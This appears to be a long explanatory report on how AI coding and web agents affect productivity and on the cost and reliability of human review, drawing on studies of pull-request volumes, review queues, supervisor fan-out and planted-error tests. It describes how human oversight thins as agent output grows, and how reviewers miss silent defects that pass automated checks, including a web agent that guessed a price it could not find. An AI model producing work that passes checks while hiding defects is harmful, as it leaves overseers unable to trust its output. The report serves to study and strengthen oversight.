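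The elasticity of 0.25 is therefore a tentative estimate. It comes from fitting two parameters to five results for a tool from 2022, and Demirer and colleagues describe the exercise as suggestive. They also hold human effort at each later stage fixed, while a firm can move people to wherever work is waiting. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Demirer suggests a similar change, with smaller teams and the people this frees working on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

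### How much of the loss is due to review

Much of the drop from 180% to 30% happens before a colleague sees the code, so the data don't support attributing the drop to human review. With supervised agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines of code but opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests. Part of the difference is due to agents' tendency to write wordier code. Developers' own checking, which is also a form of review, may explain another part, but GitHub's records don't include the time it takes.

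Review is one of several jobs people do after the pull request. They also decide what to build, test how the parts work together, write instructions for users and choose when to release. The study measures only the combined result, so a firm can't use these figures to predict whether instant review would increase releases a great deal or barely at all.

The later stages are also imperfect measures of output. A developer who does twice as much work on the same project still counts as working on one project. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, or hold back releases because customers dislike frequent updates. A team that releases every two weeks can put twice as many improvements into each version without changing its release count. The 30% may therefore understate the gain in finished work, although the flat usage in the app stores suggests that the uncounted gain isn't enormous.

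### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review itself, using internal records that a company provided. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a target of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

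The company's engineers began using AI in different months, and some had started before the email. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first use, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or a reorganisation, but not of a change that begins exactly when a person adopts AI, such as a decision to work harder. The main analysis used the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never adopted the tools.

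Output rose slowly, and the date of the email made little difference. When a developer started using AI, monthly pull requests rose by about 12%, and they kept rising as the developer used it more. In April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

He and colleagues don't attribute the whole doubling to AI. Their main estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase appears among all developers in the same months and could have other causes. The average effect over the whole period after adoption ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lower estimates are not clearly different from zero. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older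 ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

A public target gives people a reason to meet the number without doing more work, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the pull requests, but the median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs grew faster than the total, so the increase wasn't mostly routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day per month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks measures how much the extra code was worth.

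Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI accounted for all 23 additional monthly pull requests, each cost about $37 in computing, not counting the time spent writing instructions and checking results. If AI only multiplied output by 1.46, each pull request it added cost about $61.

### Review gave way first

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, partly because more developers were active. The number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by sending work to automated reviewers. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

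The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, according to He and colleagues. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading, so these figures measure visible effort, not the quality of the decision.

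The shares alone don't show how much work reviewers were doing, so the table applies them to 100 pull requests before the increase and to the corresponding 310 after it.

| What people did | Earlier, out of 100 | Later, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Almost all the other additional pull requests went through with an approval but no comment, or with no human review.

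The company's results therefore don't prove that a firm can double its output under strict oversight. Even at the start, one pull request in nine had no human review, and oversight loosened further as output grew. By a rough calculation, if the company had kept its original review coverage and its reviewers had got through no more than they actually did, it could have handled about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, instead of 3.1. That counts any human approval as a review. If a review needed a written comment, the figure would have been about 1.7.

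The number of active developers had grown by about half, so output per developer would have risen by about 60% if any approval counted as a review, and by about 13% if a review had to include a comment, compared with the actual 109%. The actual results could have been different, because the company might have trained more reviewers, and reviewers might have found more time if they couldn't leave work to the machines. But the figures suggest that what counts as a review matters as much as whether the firm requires one.

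AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, after controlling for size, author and month. For the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment, the whole process took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company's overall times recovered from their worst point, mainly because more work went without this kind of review.

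The best argument that the thinner review did no harm is that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change ("reverts") stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once He and colleagues adjusted for how busy the developers were. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults that the automated reviewers missed, reverts should probably have jumped.

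However, developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault and decides that removing the change is better than repairing it. The figures therefore don't include undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to change next year. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of use, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The company set no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories, so they regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

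### METR's trials with experienced developers

Both of these studies rely on people who chose when to start using AI. Becker and colleagues avoided that problem with a randomised trial, run between February and June 2025 for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and for most of the work with AI, developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

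The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Firms that rely on their staff's impressions of time saved may therefore mistake a slowdown for a gain.

Becker and colleagues chose the tasks before deciding on which ones developers could use AI, so wordier code or smaller pull requests couldn't inflate the result. They counted all the time a developer spent on a task, including prompting the AI, checking and correcting its output, and making changes after a colleague's review. They didn't count the colleague's time. If AI-written changes take longer to review, as they did at He and colleagues' company, using AI would have taken more of the project's time than the trial measured.

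The 19% slowdown describes tools from early 2025, not current ones, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers. It was also measured on large, old projects with strict standards, the kind of code in which He and colleagues later found the smallest gains.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the August 2025 experiment with newer agents, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are therefore compatible with no effect.

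METR considers even these figures unreliable because it had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part, possibly in part because the pay was $50 an hour instead of $150. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The experiment therefore left out the tasks on which AI was likely to save the most time, and METR believes the true gain was probably higher.

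*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the same data, estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to help a lot. Developers' expectations therefore seem to help predict where AI is useful, even if they overestimate the size of the benefit. But the reanalysis can't recover the tasks that nobody submitted.

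Agents also made task time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a repair takes an agent an hour but needs only ten minutes of a developer's time. The hour affects how long the customer waits, while the firm's wage costs depend on the ten minutes. A firm needs to record both to calculate realised value.

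Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good as before and no wordier, this implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output, but not that they raised it eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

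In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic as a whole was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the pace was about twice what it had been, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, staff had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. The gap between 12 and 2 can't be attributed to review, because better models also depend on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

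### Results outside software

Measured results from other kinds of work are limited. Demirer and colleagues list studies of customer support, law, consulting, writing, entrepreneurship and general office work, but none of medicine, and report that most found productivity gains of 15 to 50%. Most of the estimates are for chatbots and other early tools, which a person uses one step at a time, so they don't show what happens when an agent completes a whole case and someone has to approve it.

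These studies also tend to measure a single stage of the work. Researchers can score the output of customer service and essay writing directly, which is harder to do with programming. But a faster answer to a customer is worth less if the customer has to call back.

Publishing offers the closest parallel to the software results. Demirer and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Unlike the new apps, the additional books gave readers some benefit in total, with many titles each finding a small audience. Another study found that AI greatly increased supply in a stock image marketplace and pushed out some existing sellers. Neither study measured the work of checking the books or images before they reached the market.

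A firm outside the software industry will therefore have to collect most of this evidence itself. An insurer using agents to handle claims, for example, could count the claims drafted, approved, paid and later reopened, along with the staff hours spent at each step. If drafts triple but payments rise by only a tenth, the insurer can use the hours to tell whether claims are waiting for an approver or for something faster review wouldn't fix, such as documents from the customer.

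## Measuring and shortening the wait for a reviewer

Review latency includes queueing time, when a request waits for someone to start on it, and reviewing time, when a person works on it. If drafted claims pile up at an insurer, it needs to know whether the approver takes a long time to read each claim or a long time to get to it. In the account for one task, reviewing time belongs in r because the firm pays for it. Queueing time adds no wages but delays the work, so the loss from the delay belongs in q.

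### Logging the two parts

A firm can separate them by recording when the agent makes each request, when the reviewer opens it and when the reviewer decides. If the reviewer sends the work back, the agent's next request gets a new row. For the invoice fix, the log might look like this.

| Round | Agent asks | Reviewer opens | Reviewer decides | Queueing | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 11:40 | 11:52 (returned) | 100 min | 12 min |
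| 2 | 12:05 | 14:05 | 14:10 (approved) | 120 min | 5 min |

The reviewer approved the fix 250 minutes after the first request. The reviewer spent 17 of those minutes reading, and the agent spent 13 making corrections. Nobody worked on the fix for the other 220 minutes. A tool that halved the reading time would have saved less than nine minutes.

The opening time is the hardest of the three to get. Comments and decisions leave a record, but reading usually doesn't, so a log built from comments alone includes some reading time in the waiting time. Asking reviewers to press a "start" button helps, as does timing a small sample by hand.

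Recording the wait in both clock hours and working hours is also useful. A request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday and opened at 9 a.m. on Monday has waited 64 clock hours but perhaps no working hours. The customer waits the full 64 hours, but hiring another weekday reviewer wouldn't shorten that wait.

### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how latency depends on a reviewer's workload. In its simplest model, one reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random, and reviews vary randomly in length around an average. As long as fewer requests arrive than the reviewer can handle,

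Mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The time in the system includes the review itself. For a reviewer who can do six reviews an hour, at ten minutes each, the formula gives these results.

| Requests per hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Mean time in the system | Of which queueing | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 46% | 18 min | 8 min | 0.8 |
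| 3 | 50% | 20 min | 10 min | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 60 min | 50 min | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 120 min | 110 min | 11 |
| 6 or more | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Doubling the load from 2.75 to 5.5 requests an hour raises the total time from about 18 minutes to 120, and the queueing time 13-fold. The reviewer reads at the same speed, but requests arrive in bunches, and someone who is busy 92% of the time has few free minutes to clear one bunch before the next arrives. A company like the one He and colleagues studied, where the load per reviewer doubled, risks this kind of delay.

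The last column equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time in the system, which is Little's law. The law holds in any stable queue, whether or not arrivals are random, so a firm can use it to estimate that time without timestamps. If 11 requests are open on average and 5.5 arrive each hour, the average request spends two hours in the system.

The formula is better for showing how delay grows than for predicting its exact length. It assumes that the reviewer has no other duties. A reviewer who can spend only half of each hour reviewing can handle three requests an hour, so their queue grows without limit if requests arrive at that rate or faster. On the other hand, an agent that has stopped to wait usually sends no further requests, which limits the queue if there are only a few agents. Reviewers under pressure may also read less carefully, which keeps the queue short but probably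 lowers the detection rate.

Overloading a reviewer can make it uneconomic to check work that was worth checking before, because the wait adds to the cost of review. If each hour of delay costs $6, the 110 minutes of queueing at 5.5 requests an hour add $11 to q. For the 98% agent in the $60 example, with a reviewer who catches half the errors, review then pays only if an undetected error costs more than $2,160, up from $1,060 without the delay.

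### When waiting costs something

Waiting adds the most time when a task needs several approvals, one after another. Suppose an agent needs two hours of running time and must stop eight times for approval, waiting an average of 15 minutes each time. The run takes 2 + 8 × 0.25 = 4 hours. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the run to three hours, while cutting the average wait to five minutes would shorten it to two hours and 40 minutes.

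Urgent work loses value while it waits for a reviewer. If the online shop sends 40 wrongly dated invoices an hour and each costs $5 to correct, a fix that waits two hours costs the shop $400. The same wait for an update to an internal manual might cost nothing.

Delays can also spread to other tasks. If three agents work in sequence and each result must be approved before it can be used, a two-hour wait at every approval delays the final result by six hours. In software, colleagues may change the same files while a pull request waits, and the agent then has to update its work and perhaps ask for another review.

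Running agents in parallel can offset the wait when tasks are independent and nobody needs any particular result soon. If a person supervises four of the four-hour runs at once, an average of one finishes every hour. Each task still takes four hours, but the firm gets as much done as if it ran one-hour tasks one at a time. This works only if the 15-minute wait for each approval is mostly queueing. If each approval takes two minutes to read, the four runs need 64 minutes of the person's time in those four hours. If each takes the full 15 minutes, they need eight hours.

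### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before office agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a formula for "fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate at once:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of someone's time, that person can supervise (20 + 5) / 5 = 5 agents. For the two-hour run, which stops every 15 minutes, one person can supervise eight agents if each approval takes two minutes and two agents if it takes 15.

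Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that two agents never need help at once, when in practice they often will. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time drones wait for an operator to the calculation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. In their simulation, this lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators needed time to notice that a drone needed attention.

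The next table shows what happens when the 20 minutes and the five minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random. A round is one stretch of work by an agent plus the person's response, and an agent counts as idle whenever it isn't running.

| Agents per person | Rounds completed per hour | Share of time each agent is idle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6 | 36% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 60% |
| 20 | 12.0 | 80% |

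Going from 5 agents to 10 raises output by about a quarter. Going from 10 to 20 adds almost nothing, because the person is already busy nearly all the time, but it doesn't reduce output either. An agent can be idle 80% of the time simply because the person has started more agents than they can attend to.

### Waiting at Anthropic

The most detailed figures on idle agents come from Anthropic, which makes AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's workforce using employment records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. In interactive Claude sessions, which an individual employee directs, about 80% of the time was spent waiting for human input, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Agents that run autonomously are not counted as interactive sessions.

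Press accounts have reported some of these figures imprecisely. The summary line of a Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for people, but the article itself correctly gives the figure as 80% of elapsed time. The difference matters because 80% of delays could be only a small part of a session.

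The article also conflates two counts of agents' working hours. According to the study, as quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents' hours overtook employees' in March 2026, counting autonomous and interactive agents together. By August, interactive agents alone worked six hours for every hour their users worked, and 19 hours in research organisations. The two counts cover different agents, so they don't show that the ratio grew from one to six in five months.

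The study calls the six agent hours per employee hour hours worked, which suggests that they exclude idle time. If they do, and 80% of session time was idle in August too, employees had about 30 hours of sessions open for every hour they worked. If the six hours include idle time, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour at the same idle rate. Either way, people must have been running several agents at once or leaving them running after hours.

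### What 80% idle time does and doesn't imply

A session that was idle for 80% of its duration would have finished in a fifth of the time if people had always answered instantly. The delay matters if the employee has only one session open and needs the result today.

The 80% figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' value the company lost. An idle agent is much cheaper than an idle employee, since AI companies charge mainly for the text a model processes and a waiting session processes none. The employee may also be directing other agents in the meantime, as in the table above. Some of the wait is the oversight itself, since the agent is idle while a person reads its plan before approving it. The percentage also doesn't separate agents stuck halfway through a task from finished sessions that someone left open.

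Faster answers would also have given employees more to read. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote by converting the agents' output tokens into reading time (explained in Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). One week's output would take each person in engineering and research 424 hours to read, more than ten 40-hour weeks. Financial Express gives 43 hours for finance and accounting and 35 for sales. Both are higher than the study's headline figure of half a working week for non-technical employees, perhaps because other non-technical departments have less to read.

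An engineer who set aside ten hours a week for reading would get through about 2% of the 424 hours. The other 98% did not necessarily need review, because agents produce a lot of text on the way to a result, including abandoned drafts and progress notes, and strict oversight requires approval only of what is consequential. The 424 hours are therefore an upper limit on the reading time needed, but at that volume these employees can no longer read everything.

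Managing the agents takes time too. The share of interactive sessions devoted to what the study calls "meta-work" rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Dominguez describes it as writing specifications for runs with several agents, building agents that review other agents, and monitoring automated pipelines. The 22% is a share of sessions, not of employees' hours, so it can't go directly into r. But some meta-work is oversight, and a firm that timed only approvals would miss it.

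Output per employee rose despite the waiting. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer grew to 5.1 times their earlier level, contracts processed per legal employee to 3.1 times and deals per salesperson to 1.7 times. Anthropic's fast growth and strong sales could explain some of the increase, so Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't. The adopters' output jumped after they switched, and they removed or reverted agent-written code about as often as code written by hand.

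These results don't show how much output was lost to waiting, because nobody knows what output would have been with instant answers. Demirer and colleagues found that commits are a poor guide to finished work. Anthropic's study cautions that more output may not mean more business impact, and that the adopters may already have been more productive or working on larger projects. Anthropic also sells the agents it studied. The 80% is good evidence that its employees' attention is scarce, but other firms would need to measure their own idle time before assuming the same.

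### How long agents' pull requests wait

For firms in general, the main evidence comes from companies that sell tools for managing programmers. One of them, LinearB, measures "pickup time", the wait before someone starts reviewing a pull request. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* gives a pickup time of 1,055 minutes for agents' pull requests, more than five times the 201 minutes for those written without AI.

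Blogs sometimes credit such figures to the wrong firm. The two pickup times come from LinearB. A 91% increase in review time, often quoted with them, comes from another vendor, Faros AI. It describes teams that use AI heavily, not how long agents' pull requests wait for pickup.

LinearB's figures deserve some caution because the company sells products meant to speed up review, its customers aren't a random sample of software firms, and outsiders can't check the records. The gap may also have causes other than reluctance to read agents' code. A programmer who needs a review can ask a colleague in person, and firms may give agents the less urgent tasks.

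A wait of 1,055 minutes is about 17 and a half hours. A request sent at 4 p.m. and opened at 9:35 the next morning would have waited that long, but only an hour or two of the wait would fall within working hours. If many agents finish their work late in the day, part of the gap is overnight time.

Even so, the 14 extra hours in LinearB's data suggest that queueing is a bigger problem than slow reading for many agents' pull requests. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first review to merge, which would add much less than 14 hours to a review that normally takes a few hours.

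### Comparing the remedies

A firm can shorten the wait by sending reviewers less work, making each review quicker, adding reviewers, or giving the agent something to do in the meantime. It could also use automated reviewers or stop reviewing low-risk actions, but both change what a person checks. The remedies below keep human review in place.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | The reviewer has to find their bearings more often | Nobody judges the change as a whole |
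| Batching | Some work waits longer | Reviewers skim a long batch |
| Fixed response times | Reviewers need free time in their day | Reviewers meet the target by reading less |
| More reviewers | Training, and interruptions for more people | New reviewers don't know the work |
| Continuing reversible work | Wasted computing when the reviewer says no | Some of the work can't be undone after all |

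**Letting the agent continue** is probably the best place to start because it takes no extra staff time. In the two-hour run, the agent could begin the next 15-minute step on a separate copy while it waits for approval of the last one. Only the final approval would hold it up, so the run would take two hours and 15 minutes. If reviewers refuse one request in ten and each refusal wastes the next step, the run would take about ten minutes longer on average, or about two hours and 25 minutes instead of four hours.

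An agent can keep working while it waits for a reviewer, even under strict oversight, as long as nothing consequential takes effect before approval. For example, it can safely draft the next email but must wait for approval to send it. Working ahead is less useful when reviewers often refuse, or when each step depends so heavily on the last that a refusal wastes all the later work.

**Smaller changes** help because one long review holds up everything behind it. If nine reviews in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average is still ten minutes, but at 5.5 requests an hour the mean queueing time is 179 minutes, compared with 110 in the simple model. Splitting each 55-minute change into 11 five-minute pieces would reduce the mean queueing time to about 28 minutes, provided the agent submits each piece as soon as it is finished.

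But splitting can also lengthen the wait. If each piece takes one extra minute because the reviewer has to work out where it fits, the reviewer gets 61 minutes of work every hour, and the queue grows without limit. An overloaded team should split changes only where each piece makes sense on its own.

**Making requests easier to answer** has no such drawback. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, suggests instructing agents to present two or three options, the one they recommend and what happens next under each. If clearer requests halved the average review from ten minutes to five, capacity would double to 12 requests an hour. With 5.5 requests arriving an hour, the mean time from request to decision would fall from 120 minutes to about nine. However, a busy reviewer may accept the recommendation without checking it. Fortin works for a company that sells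 approval software and offers this as advice, without having tested it.

**Batching** can apply to the agent's requests or to the reviewer's reading. If the agent combines its eight approval requests into two and the latency per request stays the same, the run takes two and a half hours. The agent may then go further on a mistaken assumption before anyone corrects it, and each request will take longer to read.

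Fortin recommends answering an agent's blocking questions as they arrive, but reading finished work only once or twice a day. Suppose a reviewer has 12 ten-minute reviews and loses five minutes whenever they switch from other work. The reviews take 180 minutes if done one at a time and 130 in two batches. If batching makes each item wait two hours longer on average, it saves money only if each hour of delay costs less than about $2 per item. Batching would suit documentation, but not a fix for an invoice fault.

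The hard part is telling which requests are urgent. An Anthropic engineer cited by Fortin compared the job to looking after small children, who can make as much fuss over an unopened drink as over a cut finger. If agents labeled each request as blocking or finished, and gave any deadline, the reviewer wouldn't have to open every one to find out.

**Fixed response times** make the wait predictable but don't add capacity. In the simple model, a reviewer who can do six reviews an hour can answer 95% of requests within an hour only if no more than three arrive per hour. The firm has to keep half of the reviewer's time free of reviews and can fill it only with work the reviewer can drop at short notice. Fixed response times make sense for urgent or blocking requests. If a firm promises them for every request without reducing the load, reviewers can meet them only by reading less, so the log should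 show time spent reviewing alongside total response time.

**Adding reviewers** has the largest effect on an overloaded queue. At 5.5 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the mean time for waiting and review from 120 minutes to about 13. Giving each reviewer a separate queue with half the requests cuts it only to about 18 minutes, because one reviewer may be free while the other has a backlog.

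Adding a second reviewer doesn't change the total hours of reviewing, since the same requests need reading, but the firm has to train that person and interrupt their other work. This is likely to be worthwhile for a firm whose only reviewer is busy 92% of the time. It is harder to justify where few people understand the work, because an inexperienced reviewer may take longer and miss more.

Once the reviewer is fully occupied, starting fewer agents shortens each round and barely reduces output. Fortin passes on the advice to stop starting new work when finished changes pile up, and the fan-out table supports it. With 10 agents instead of 20, the person completes almost as many rounds an hour, and each round takes about 50 minutes instead of 100.

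## Checking whether review catches errors

A firm that has shortened its review queue still doesn't know whether its reviews catch errors. A reviewer who misses most of an agent's errors costs as much per hour as one who finds nearly all of them, and the agent waits just as long. The firm sees the difference only later, in losses from the errors that got through.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 of the $60 tasks from the earlier example and gets 200 wrong. An undetected error costs $300, and a person reviews every task for ten minutes at a dollar a minute. Each error caught saves $240, because someone still has to spend $60 redoing the task.

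| Detection rate | Cost of review | Errors caught | Cost per error caught | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 | 180 | $56 | $33,200 |
| 50% | $10,000 | 100 | $100 | $14,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 | 40 | $250 | −$400 |

By the break-even rule, this review is no longer worthwhile when the detection rate falls below about 21%. Weak review can also cause harm that the table doesn't include, because managers who believe someone is checking the work may give the agent riskier tasks.

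### Finding out how many errors reviewers miss

Review records show how many errors a reviewer caught, but not how many there were. The most direct way to find out is to put known errors into finished work, add that work to the review queue and note which errors the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained.

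A small sample of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range is still 40% to 60%. A hundred ten-minute reviews cost $1,000, and somebody has to make sure that no planted error takes effect. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's own. Its past mistakes are probably the best source, though they leave out kinds of mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

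A second reviewer checking the same work makes it possible to estimate detection rates without planting errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch, another finds 24 without seeing the first one's results, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, an estimated detection rate of 75%. The second found 18 of the first's 30, an estimated rate of 60%. The batch then contained about 40 errors (30 × 24 / 18), of which the two reviewers together found 36 and missed about four.

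This calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If the batch also contained 20 subtle errors that neither could see, their lists would be the same, but the first reviewer's true catch rate would be 50%. Second reviews therefore tend to overstate both reviewers' catch rates, especially if the reviewers have the same training or follow the same checklist.

Defects that surface later provide another estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers caught 30 errors in March's work and customers had reported ten more by the end of June, the rate was at most 75%, and lower if some errors are still undiscovered. The method takes little extra work if the firm already logs complaints and can trace each one back to a review, but it's slow, since a flaw in a long contract may not surface for years.

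Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for indirect signs of trouble, such as reviews that don't get longer as the work gets more complicated, or a falling rate of rejections. A falling rejection rate may also mean that the agent has improved. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to meet it.

### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

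Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in the work of a programming agent. They had 36 people who knew at least basic Python each complete six short tasks. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks and failed the automated checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

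Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They recognised four more but failed to fix them. A reviewer could have sent those four back, so counting them gives a detection rate of 45%. Lack of effort doesn't explain most of the misses, since participants went beyond the compulsory checks in all but six cases.

| Where the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
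| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time but the hardest one only 8% of the time, so a detection rate from one kind of error may be useless for another.

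In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. A manager will learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked is somewhat more useful, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. They rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect.

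Time spent on a task was a clearer sign of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that gap must be repair time, so it doesn't prove that looking longer would have found the remaining defects. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart data, but neither reliably separated successes from failures.

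People who called themselves beginners at programming fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. But if the gap is real, an advanced programmer could cost three times as much per hour as a beginner and still be cheaper per defect fixed, assuming they take equally long.

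Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Regular feedback from planted errors may therefore raise the detection rate as well as measure it, though practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement.

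These results could understate or overstate how many errors a professional team would catch. Reviewers who know a project and have to live with the consequences may do better, and one participant admitted that the tasks felt too unimportant to check carefully. But two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, and a reviewer who meets one error in fifty tasks has much less reason to keep looking.

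### A better display that didn't raise detection

People who checked an agent's web research also missed many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and shows the user a record of its steps.

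In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

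The second study compared summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task versus six and a half for the other two. Each format came with different tasks, so the formats may not explain the whole difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

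For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the old one. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6.

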